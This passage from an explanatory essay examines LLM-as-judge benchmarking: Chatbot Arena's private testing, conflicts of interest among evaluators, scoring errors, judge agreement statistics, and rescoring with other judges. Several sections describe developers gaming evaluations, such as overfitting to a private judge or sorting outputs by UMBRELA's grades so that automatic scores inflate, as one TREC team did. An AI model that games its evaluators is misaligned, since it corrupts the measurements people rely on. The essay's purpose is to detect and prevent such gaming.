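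Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

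Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the effect of choosing a version that suits Arena's voters, because it will keep suiting them. That version may be better in general or only better at pleasing these voters, and the votes don't show which.

Arena had first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed, because this policy lets companies test dozens of models and release the one that scores highest.

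Access to data was unequal too. Companies that run their own models for the site see every prompt users send to those models, while developers who rely on a third party to run theirs can often request only 20% of the prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers also get more data by testing more private versions. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were sent again word for word in January.

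The two sides report different shares of data for open models mostly because they define "open" differently. The claim that Arena disputes gives about 9%, while Arena's own count is 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, which the paper puts at 8.9%. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Arena also objects that the paper's experiment on training with Arena data used a fixed set of queries and an automatic judge. This objection is fair, and it means nobody has shown how much the data would raise a model's score with Arena's human voters.

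Arena denies favouring large companies. It says it published its testing policy in March 2024, any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and Cohere tested more unreleased models in early 2025 than OpenAI or xAI did. Cohere's researchers say they tested those models for the study and had never tested privately before. A policy open to every developer can still favour companies that know about it and have many versions to test.

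*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing the score of every privately tested version and limiting each company to about three at a time. Arena did not promise either, but it said it would mark retired models and state explicitly that everyone may test several versions. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes were in.

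Chatbot Arena relies on human voters, whose tastes vary and change. A private language-model judge repeats the same errors, so a developer with privileged access to one could learn more from each test.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at the current rate, Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the company's valuation as $3.1 billion. An evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to keep large customers happy, though these figures don't show that money affects the rankings. In a small simulated comparison, Dave and colleagues let companies pay for extra submissions. Market concentration moved in one direction when language models did the planning and in the other when fixed rules did, so the result is unclear.

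In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Their main example is Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and lists OpenAI and Cohere among its customers. Such a company could design tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini argue that its rankings may favour clients even if it acts in good faith, because the same experts may write the training data and judge the results.

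The researchers tested this with two imaginary companies, Alpha and Beta, using GPT-4o as Alpha's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Beta's. Each company answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. Both companies then compared the two models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval queries, which were not among the training instructions.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on Alpha's data | Preferred the model trained on Beta's data |
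|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The choice of judge decided which model came first. On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, Alpha's client led by 7 points when Alpha was the judge and trailed by 81 when Beta was. Neither company saw the test queries in advance or tried to favour anyone. The experiment had no neutral judge, so it can't show which company was closer to the truth. Language models may also favour their own style more than human experts do.

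Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish their financial ties and separate the two sides of the business, as banks must. Readers can also check public judge scores for signs of favouritism, but if the judge and its scores are private, they have to trust the evaluator.

### When the judge's owner is also a competitor

The conflict is greatest when the owner of a private judge builds or sells one of the ranked models. The owner's developers may have unlimited use of the judge, while their rivals can only use a similar one. The earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers gives a rough idea of the advantage. The real gain in quality is the same with either judge, but the private judge overrates answers more if the developer used it to choose them.

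| Who can use the judge | Owner's model overrated by | Rival's model overrated by | Owner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| No developer | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Only the owner | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Hiding the judge from everyone but the owner makes the rivals' scores more accurate, but biases the comparison between the owner's model and theirs. A judge that every developer can use would better serve someone choosing between those models, even though all the scores would then be too high. Open access still doesn't make competition completely equal, since a richer developer can afford to search through more answers.

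The owner can have an advantage without cheating. The people who wrote the rubric may have talked to the people who trained the model, or both teams may have hired the same experts. If the judge is built on the owner's own language model, it may also give higher scores to answers in that model's style. Banning the developers from using the judge would remove only part of the advantage, and outsiders couldn't check whether the company had obeyed the ban.

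A benchmark's makers also have some freedom in how they combine scores. In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer who picks the payment rates after seeing the results does at least as well as one who picks them by coin toss. If a benchmark's owner has a model in the ranking, the same freedom would let the owner pick weights that put its own model first.

The simplest remedy is for the owner to leave its own model out of the ranking. The other models' scores remain comparable, provided none of their developers has had special access. Dave and colleagues note that independent evaluators have proposed standards on when to withdraw from an evaluation and on payments that depend on the outcome. The owner could also hand the judge to an organisation with no model in the ranking, though this does nothing about what the developers have already learned. A disclosure statement is easier to arrange,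 but readers would still not know how many points to deduct. If the owner's model stays in the ranking, withholding the judge scores hinders every developer except the owner, which is best placed to tune its model to the judge.

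## What can outsiders no longer check when the scores are missing?

Published benchmark results can be wrong because the makers combined the judge's scores badly or attached them to the wrong answers, or because the judge is unreliable or biased. Outsiders can find some of these problems from a table of averages, but they need the judge's score for each answer to find the others.

### A component on the wrong scale

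The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge was a competition for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Its organisers re-examined their own ranking afterwards. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, explain that teams competed in a planning track and an execution track, each with the score

C = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

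where the hidden score comes from scenarios the teams never saw and t-match is a semantic matching score. The final score gave planning a weight of 40% and execution 60%. The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1. A component that was meant to count for 10% therefore added at most 0.05 points per track.

Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.002 points, and WaterLevel came second with 56.775. Other scoring choices would have reversed the order:

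| Scoring rule | Winner | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.227 |
| Without t-match | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.230 |
| Both tracks weighted equally | WaterLevel | 0.398 |
| With t-match on a scale of 0 to 100 | WaterLevel | 0.126 |

T-match slightly favoured WaterLevel, so it shrank the winner's lead from 0.230 to 0.227. On the correct scale, its effect would have been 100 times as large. The teams in third and fourth place, 0.001 points apart, would also have changed places.

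Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and t-match scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. Some combinations were extreme, such as ignoring one track completely, so the figure is little help in estimating how likely it is that the wrong team won. The track weights were also a legitimate choice, unlike the mismatched scale, which was a mistake.

Outsiders would have needed only the formula and each team's three component scores to find this mistake, not the judge scores for individual scenarios. A benchmark maker who withholds judge scores can still publish the formula and the component scores.

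The winner's public planning score is harder to explain. The retrospective lists it as 71.43 but elsewhere treats the same entry as tied at 72.73. Each track had 11 public scenarios worth 100/11 points each, so a team could score 63.64 or 72.73 but nothing in between. Five passes out of seven would give 71.43. The published total fits the lower figure, since 0.6 × 71.43 + 0.3 × 45.45 is 56.49, and t-match can account for the small gap to the official 56.528. The higher figure would have widened the winner's lead by about 0.3 points. Only the grades for the individual scenarios can show where 71.43 came from. The organisers say they are releasing the scoring traces, so someone may be able to find out.

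### Scores nobody kept

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models harm patients by leaving out medical information they need. Six models answered 60 clinical questions. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 785 of the answers for harm by omission (0 to 4) and harm by commission (0 to 3), which means saying something dangerous. It also recorded which critical actions from a doctor's checklist each answer covered, and explained its grades.

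For 245 of the 785 answers, only the omission score is available, because it appears in a table in the paper. Readers can still recompute the results on omission, but not the average commission scores, the test of whether those scores were close to zero, or the overall rates at which answers covered the critical actions.

Gringras predicted that every model would average at most 0.5 for commission harm, and reports that four of the six did. One of the four, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 0.48 over 132 answers. Three or four more points in total would have raised that average above 0.5, so a few mistaken entries could have changed the count, and outsiders can't check for them without the scores.

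*IatroBench* also shows how a score can be matched to the wrong answer. The paper compares two judges, Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, that graded the same benchmark. Earlier versions paired 540 of Opus's scores with Gemini's scores for different answers to the same questions. Correcting the pairs lowered the measured agreement from 0.045 or 0.066, depending on the version, to 0.014, where 0 means no better than chance. The conclusion that the two judges barely agree still held, but an outsider with only the published agreement figure couldn't have spotted the mismatch.

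A released score file can still contain errors. In the *IatroBench* file, scores for other answers had replaced five of the original records, though the paper's analyses use the originals. The raw responses and judge scores are available from the author on request.

### How often is the judge wrong?

If a benchmark's makers publish a judge's rate of agreement with human graders but keep the scores behind it private, readers can't recalculate the agreement using a different measure. The choice of measure can make a large difference to the result.

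*Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges using two measures. Exact match is the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. One of the tests was MT-Bench, in which experts had compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa there, at 0.511, but its exact match was 0.849. Across all 21 judges, exact match was on average 39 points higher than kappa.

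The paper attributes the gap between exact match (0.849) and kappa (0.511) to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. That rate is too low to explain the gap, because it would give a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%. More likely, the exact-match figure leaves out cases the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from how the judges handled ties.

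The planned release of the paper's roughly 541,000 individual verdicts would settle this, since anyone could then compute both measures on the same cases.

Outsiders can also use the verdicts to look for errors that an agreement rate hides. Each judge compared the same pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. It was also the most consistent judge on repeated questions, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. A maker who reported only this reliability would make the judge look excellent despite its position bias.

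One of the paper's more surprising findings is that none of the 21 judges showed more than a negligible correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, although *Turning Bias into Bugs* found that every judge it tested favoured longer answers. With the verdicts, a critic could also check whether judges favour the longer answer when the experts considered both equally good.

A judge's error rate applies only to the judge and answers that the humans checked. In *IatroBench*, two doctors graded 100 answers using the rubric that Gemini had used, and one of them agreed with Gemini about as well as with the other doctor. But the main results come from Opus's scores, which exist for only seven of those answers. Opus gave the seven an average omission score of 1.43, while the doctors gave 0.14 and 0.00. Opus followed a stricter procedure, so the gap doesn't prove that it was wrong,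 but the doctors' agreement with Gemini is not evidence for Opus's scores.

### Does the judge favour its own family?

A judge may give high scores to models from its own developer because it likes their style or because those models are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates the two explanations with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form:

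judge score = severity + β × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

Severity is how generous or strict the judge is overall, and β is how strongly its scores follow human scores. Self-bias applies only when a judge grades its own answer, and family bias only when it grades a related model's answer.

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average score of 8 and a rival's answers 7, while human raters give them 7.5 and 7. If the judge's scores rise by one point for each point of human-rated quality (β = 1), better quality explains half a point of the judge's one-point difference, and self-bias explains the other half. Without the human scores, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from quality and how much from self-bias.

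Two averages per model are enough for a rough estimate of how much the judge favors its own answers, but individual scores allow a much better one. With individual scores, outsiders can check whether the judge still prefers its own answer when people rated it and another model's answer equally, and whether the preference is limited to certain kinds of question.

The choice of judge had a large effect in *IatroBench*, which measures whether a model withholds more from a patient than from a doctor asking about the same case. Opus was both a judge and a tested model. When Opus was the judge, the gap was 0.65 points for its own answers, the largest of any model, and 0.38 for Llama 4's. When Gemini was the judge, the gaps were 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Llama 4. The two judges graded partly different answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. In a separate check with several judges, Anthropic's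 models gave the highest omission scores, Google's gave the lowest, and OpenAI's fell in between. This shows that the judges differed in severity, but it isn't evidence that any of them favoured models from its own family.

### Finding faulty questions

Judge scores can also reveal problems with the benchmark itself. Test designers in education have long used two statistics to find such problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper that makes the main case against withholding, applies them to AI benchmarks. Both are calculated for each item, or question, on the test. Item difficulty, p, is the average score on the item as a share of the maximum, so despite its name, a higher value means an easier item. Item discrimination, r, is the correlation between the models' scores on the item and their total scores on all the other items.

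In this invented example, five models answer five questions, and the judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty p | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Discrimination r | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −0.87 | |

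Q2 and Q5 are equally difficult, but the stronger models pass Q2 and fail Q5. Models A to E score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the other four questions, and only the three weakest, C, D and E, pass Q5. The reference answer to Q5 may be wrong, or the judge may be rejecting a correct answer that only strong models give. If the Q5 grades should be reversed, B and C, now tied at 60%, would score 80% and 40%.

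Real analyses need far more than five models, because chance alone can produce a negative correlation in such a small group. The position paper used 72 models for 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Some questions did a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones, even though experts had reviewed them.

A negative correlation between the scores on a question and the total scores is a reason to inspect the question, but it doesn't prove that the question is faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that every question should correlate positively with the total if the total captures all that matters about a model's ability. If a benchmark measures several unrelated skills, a sound question can correlate negatively. They flagged suspicious questions on nine benchmarks, and on the benchmark where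 their method worked best, experts confirmed evident flaws in 84% of the flagged questions. Such flaws can greatly change a ranking. After other researchers corrected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more elaborate method on seven benchmarks and 114 models. For each question, they fitted two curves showing how the chance of giving the official answer depends on a model's ability. One curve assumes that an arbitrarily strong model would always give the official answer, and the other that it never would. They then computed

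Δ = fit of the "never" curve − fit of the "always" curve

where fit is the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well a curve explains the models' answers. A positive Δ means that stronger models tend to reject the official answer. Of the 200 questions with the highest Δ, 95% had a wrong official answer, although the check relied on the combined opinion of strong language models and not on human experts. In one case, the official choice was a reply claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

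In the same data, one reward model agreed with the official answer 78% of the time when that answer was wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that the model had either seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to the benchmark, but they can't tell which.

This kind of test could also reveal overfitting to a judge. An overfitted system should do unusually well on answers that the judge passes and human experts reject. Outsiders need the judge scores to find those answers, so withholding the scores to prevent overfitting also makes overfitting harder to detect.

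### The case for releasing every score

The position paper argues that benchmark makers should by default publish each item's content, test conditions, model responses and scores. Makers already produce this data when they run a benchmark, but usually discard it after computing the averages. Without it, the paper argues, nobody can tell whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to.

To show that such releases are feasible, its researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items by 444 models. Each response comes with one or more scores, the model's settings and the exact input. The archive uses a single format so researchers can combine data from different benchmarks. Coverage ranges from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

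*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had to use average scores to put many benchmarks on a common scale, because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. As a result, splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

The position paper's most striking example comes from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. In one task, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right or wrong. If the task measured only deduction, the correct answer shouldn't affect the grouping, but it did:

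| Group of questions | Answer is "cat" | Answer is "mouse" | Answer is "sheep" | Answer is "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 221 | 225 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 326 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 240 | 0 |

All but nine questions are in the main group for their answer. The counts add up to 1,021, though the paper's text gives the total as 1,000. Some models apparently do better when the answer is "wolf" because they tend to name wolves as something to fear, and in an average score this tendency would look like deduction.

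This is good evidence for publishing results on individual questions but weaker evidence for publishing judge scores. The bAbI and MMLU-Pro questions have fixed answers, so anyone with the models' responses and the answer key can work out the scores. On a benchmark that needs a judge, the scores contain information that the rest of the release lacks.

The position paper concedes that conversion and quality control take work, although the makers don't have to run any model again. A more serious objection is that publishing items makes contamination worse. The paper replies that developers can filter known test items out of their training data more easily if the items are public, and that outsiders can use the responses to investigate suspected contamination. It also accepts that makers may hold back some items, give access only to verified researchers who agree to terms of use, or delay a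 release, for example by one evaluation cycle. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work in practice.

The paper does not discuss the objection that developers could overfit to a judge. Filtering the training data wouldn't prevent this, because a developer who tunes a system on judge scores does so deliberately. Restricting access or delaying the release could help, since both keep the scores from developers for a while but still let some auditors see them.

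### What new labels or a new judge can replace

New human grades can show how good the published answers are, but outsiders can't calculate a private judge's error rate without its score for each answer. Suppose the judge and human experts each passed 70% of a model's answers. The judge may have agreed with the experts on every answer, or it may have wrongly passed 30% of the answers and wrongly failed another 30%. If the experts had passed 65%, outsiders would know only that the judge was wrong on at least 5% of the answers.

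| Check | What outsiders can do without the judge scores | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and scales in the final score | Recompute it from each model's component averages | Find wrong entries or scores matched to the wrong answers |
| The judge's error rate | Collect human labels and compare averages | Learn the actual rate or find the judge's mistakes |
| Bias towards a model family | Collect human labels and see whether the family's averages are too high | Compare how the judge graded equally good answers |
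| Faulty questions | Grade the answers with another judge, or ask experts to review the questions | Find questions that only the original judge graded badly |
| Correcting scores for overfitting | Use a different judge's scores | Fit a correction such as MINTADJUST to the original judge |

If outsiders can rerun the original judge, how many of its scores they recover depends on its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* cites research in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Companies also change the models behind their services, sometimes without notice, so the same name may later refer to a different judge.

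Outsiders also need to know exactly which version of the grader to run. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, repeatedly found papers that describe how a grader works without naming its version. The original paper on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, doesn't identify the version of the dataset or the grader. One person did the scoring for their audit, and another might have judged some borderline cases differently.

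The original scores also show where a rerun differs from the first run. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) graded models' answers with its own software and compared the results, question by question, with those of HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The two sets of scores agreed closely on GSM8K but often disagreed on some other tests, and in some cases one set had more answers marked correct. With only HELM's averages, the researchers would have seen that the overall scores differed, but not on which questions.

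A benchmark maker that withholds scores can still release them later or show them to an auditor, if it has kept the scores and a record of which answer each one belongs to. That is no longer possible for the 245 *IatroBench* answers with missing fields. Opus could grade those answers again, but the new scores might differ from the ones behind the published results.

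## Can outsiders grade the released outputs again and reach the same result?

Benchmark makers who keep their judge scores private can argue that outsiders don't need them, because anyone can re-score the released generations with another judge. If that works, outsiders should get the same ranking of models, and perhaps the same scores. Researchers have mostly tested whether the rankings match, usually with Kendall's tau.

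### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau (τ) looks at every pair of models and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, opposite rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0. Suppose human raters and two judges rank five models, which make ten pairs:

| Place | Human raters | Judge X | Judge Y |
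|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | C |
| 2 | B | B | A |
| 3 | C | D | B |
| 4 | D | E | D |
| 5 | E | C | E |

Judge X puts C below D and E, but otherwise agrees with the raters. Eight pairs are in the same order and two are reversed, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Judge Y also reverses two pairs, by putting C above A and B, so its τ is also 0.6. But only Judge X ranks the right model first. The two judges disagree on whether C ranks above or below each of the other four models, so the τ between them is only 0.2.

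The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. With a τ of 0.8, for example, one pair in ten is reversed.

### 48 judges and 63 systems

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) at IBM re-scored the answers published with Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, without having to run any of the systems that wrote them. By September 2024 there were answers from 63 systems, about 32,000 in total. The 48 judges were eight reward models, which are trained to score answers, and ten language models, each used with four kinds of prompt. They produced 1.5 million scores. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

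The ten best judge models had a τ between 0.78 and 0.83 with the human ranking. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, reversed about one pair in twelve, and anyone can download it. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the judging prompt and the rule for combining scores that worked best for each model, and outsiders can't make that choice without a human ranking to compare with. But the human votes came from similar prompts rather than the same ones, which may have lowered the agreement.

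The results also limit how much the judges can disagree. Two judges can order a pair differently only if one of them disagrees with the human ranking. The two best judges had τ values of 0.83 and 0.82, so they reversed 8.5% and 9% of the pairs. They can therefore disagree with each other on at most 17.5% of pairs, so the τ between them is at least 0.65.

They probably agree more than that, partly because judges share some errors. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which humans ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38th among the judges. An outsider who re-scored the answers with a second judge would probably have repeated both mistakes.

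Even when the order of the systems stayed the same, the size of the differences between them often changed. Where people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to pick it more than 90% of the time.

### Newer judges on the same answers

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, repeated the exercise with five newer judges. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025 on answers from nine systems, and showed each judge the same pairs of answers in both orders. Nine systems make 36 pairs of systems, so the number of reversed pairs can be calculated from τ. The table also gives Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures each judge's agreement with the users' votes, corrected for chance.

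| Judge | κ with individual votes | τ with the human ranking | Reversed pairs out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8 before they collected the results, but it was 0.67. The low kappas are less worrying than they look, because each is a comparison with a single vote by one user, and the quirks of individual users largely cancel out in a ranking.

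Luna's result may not be typical of the model, since it ran with reasoning turned off. The table shows that the cheap Haiku's judgments match the preferences of Arena's users more closely than the larger Opus's do. It doesn't show that Haiku is the better judge, because those users may care more about presentation and less about correctness.

Outsiders often check a judge by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems where users had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the users on 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so using both added nothing. Luna gave a clear result on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Haiku and Luna agreed on eight pairs and were right on seven of them, which left the other 15 pairs undecided.

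A second judge can therefore expose a bad one, but many comparisons are left undecided, and agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are right. Collecting more verdicts from a bad judge doesn't help either. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna didn't reliably reproduce the users' preference on 16 of the 23 pairs, while 25 to 100 human votes were enough for every pair. An outsider with a limited budget may do better to collect a few hundred human labels and use them to choose the judge.

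### What reference answers contribute

Judges in both studies had no reference answer when deciding which answers were good. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200, and three experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

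How much the reference helped depended mostly on whether the judge could answer the question itself. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, again as Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: expert reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
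| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. With one, even the small Qwen model graded responses to these questions much better than GPT-4o did without one. A reference answer the judge wrote itself helped little or not at all.

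Published references therefore make outside grading much more reliable, and the choice of judge should matter less when every judge has the same correct answer. Current models can answer far more questions than these five could, so they need references less often. But makers of difficult benchmarks choose questions that the best models get wrong, and judges need references most on those questions.

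The reference also has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 with the expert reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also checked 40 of MT-Bench's references, which GPT-4 wrote, and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15. Outsiders using a faulty reference would tend to repeat the original judge's mistakes, as with a faulty rubric, but publishing the references at least lets someone find and correct the errors.

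### Pass or fail

Judges also agree better when a rubric divides the grading into small yes-or-no checks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compared three judges built on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with human graders on 732 rubric items. The judges gave the same grade as the humans on 97%, 97% and 95% of the items, respectively.

Small differences can still add up if an answer has to pass every item. The 732 items came from 60 submissions, or about 12 each. If a judge differs from humans on 3% of items at random, it will differ on at least one item in about a third of the submissions. Many of those submissions would fail anyway on other items, but a nearly perfect one may pass with one judge and fail with another. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, warns that a single item rated differently can change its own all-or-nothing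 verdicts, even when the same judge grades twice.

Graders agree less when they can give partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had agreement scores with human graders of 0.72 to 0.76 when there were two grades, but 0.53 to 0.57 when there was a third grade for partial success.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer two grades. Under mild assumptions, even a weak pass-or-fail judge is enough to recover the true ranking, but this isn't guaranteed with three or more grades. For example, a lenient judge might pass 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, while a strict judge passes 60% and 10%. If those rates are the same for every model, models with more good answers have higher expected pass rates under either judge.

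| Share of good answers | Score from the lenient judge | Score from the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% |
| 60% | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% |

The judges rank the two models in the same order, though their scores differ by 20 points. The order holds only if a judge makes errors at the same rate for both models, so a judge that favours one of them can reverse it.

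Suppose the grades are 0, 1 and 2. Half of one model's answers deserve 0 and half deserve 2, while all of another model's answers deserve 1. The two models should tie with an average of 1. A judge that rounds every 1 up to 2 puts the second model ahead, and a judge that rounds every 1 down to 0 puts it behind. Neither judge gives a worse answer a higher grade than a better one, yet they rank the two models in opposite order.

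### Prompts and settings that don't carry over

If the makers publish their judge's prompt, outsiders may try it with a different model. Gera and colleagues found that the kind of prompt affected a judge's ranking nearly as much as the choice of model did. Prompts that asked for a score usually produced better rankings than prompts that asked for a comparison with a fixed model's answer, but GPT-4o was the notable exception. Makers who developed their prompt with GPT-4o might therefore have chosen the comparison format, and outsiders who reused it with another model would probably get a worse ranking.

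Krumdick and colleagues, however, saw no meaningful change when they reworded their grading instructions. Changing the judge's task seems to matter more than changing the wording.

Some settings can't carry over from one judge to another. A published configuration may specify a temperature of 0 to make the grades more repeatable, but three of Han and Kim's five judges didn't accept a temperature setting. Companies also offer different controls for how long their models reason, so Han and Kim couldn't make the reasoning settings uniform.

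### When systems use the judge's own method

Even good agreement between a judge and human raters may not last once developers build the judge's method into their systems. The best-known example comes from TREC, the yearly evaluation of search systems, where human assessors traditionally grade how relevant each retrieved passage is to a query. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced a language-model judge for this job, an open-source reproduction of one developed for Microsoft's Bing. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) then compared UMBRELA's ranking of 75 systems with the human ranking, found a τ of 0.89, and concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors.

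Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They pointed out that very weak systems are easy to tell apart and raise the overall τ. They also simulated what would happen if every system sorted its passages by UMBRELA's grades as a last step before submitting them.

| Systems compared | τ with the human ranking, original systems | τ after sorting by UMBRELA |
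|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The top 60 systems best show the drop caused by the sorting, with τ falling from about 0.85 to 0.63. The 0.89 covers a larger group that includes the weakest systems. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor, and the sorting made it only slightly worse. A τ of −0.40 for the top five means UMBRELA reversed seven of the ten pairs. Human assessors had graded only 27 queries, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement among systems this close together.

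Sorting by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the systems' scores from human assessors too, but UMBRELA then overrated the results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with its grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human grades. Developers could no longer use UMBRELA to tell which system was best.

Developers don't need the exact judge for this. One team at TREC 2024 sorted its passages with GPT-4o and prompts from other papers to show that automatic grading can be gamed. The automatic judge, UMBRELA, ranked the team's entry fifth, while human assessors ranked it 28th. Even so, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) found that UMBRELA was consistently the best or second-best of the methods compared at reproducing human rankings of systems.

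Outsiders can't rely much on a judge's past agreement with humans if developers have since adopted that judge or a similar one. Human grades for some of the newest systems' answers would show whether the judge still agrees with humans.

### One scorer or many

Scores in different papers can be compared only if everyone uses one fixed judge, but then they all contain that judge's errors. Letting everyone choose their own judge would keep any single set of errors from dominating.

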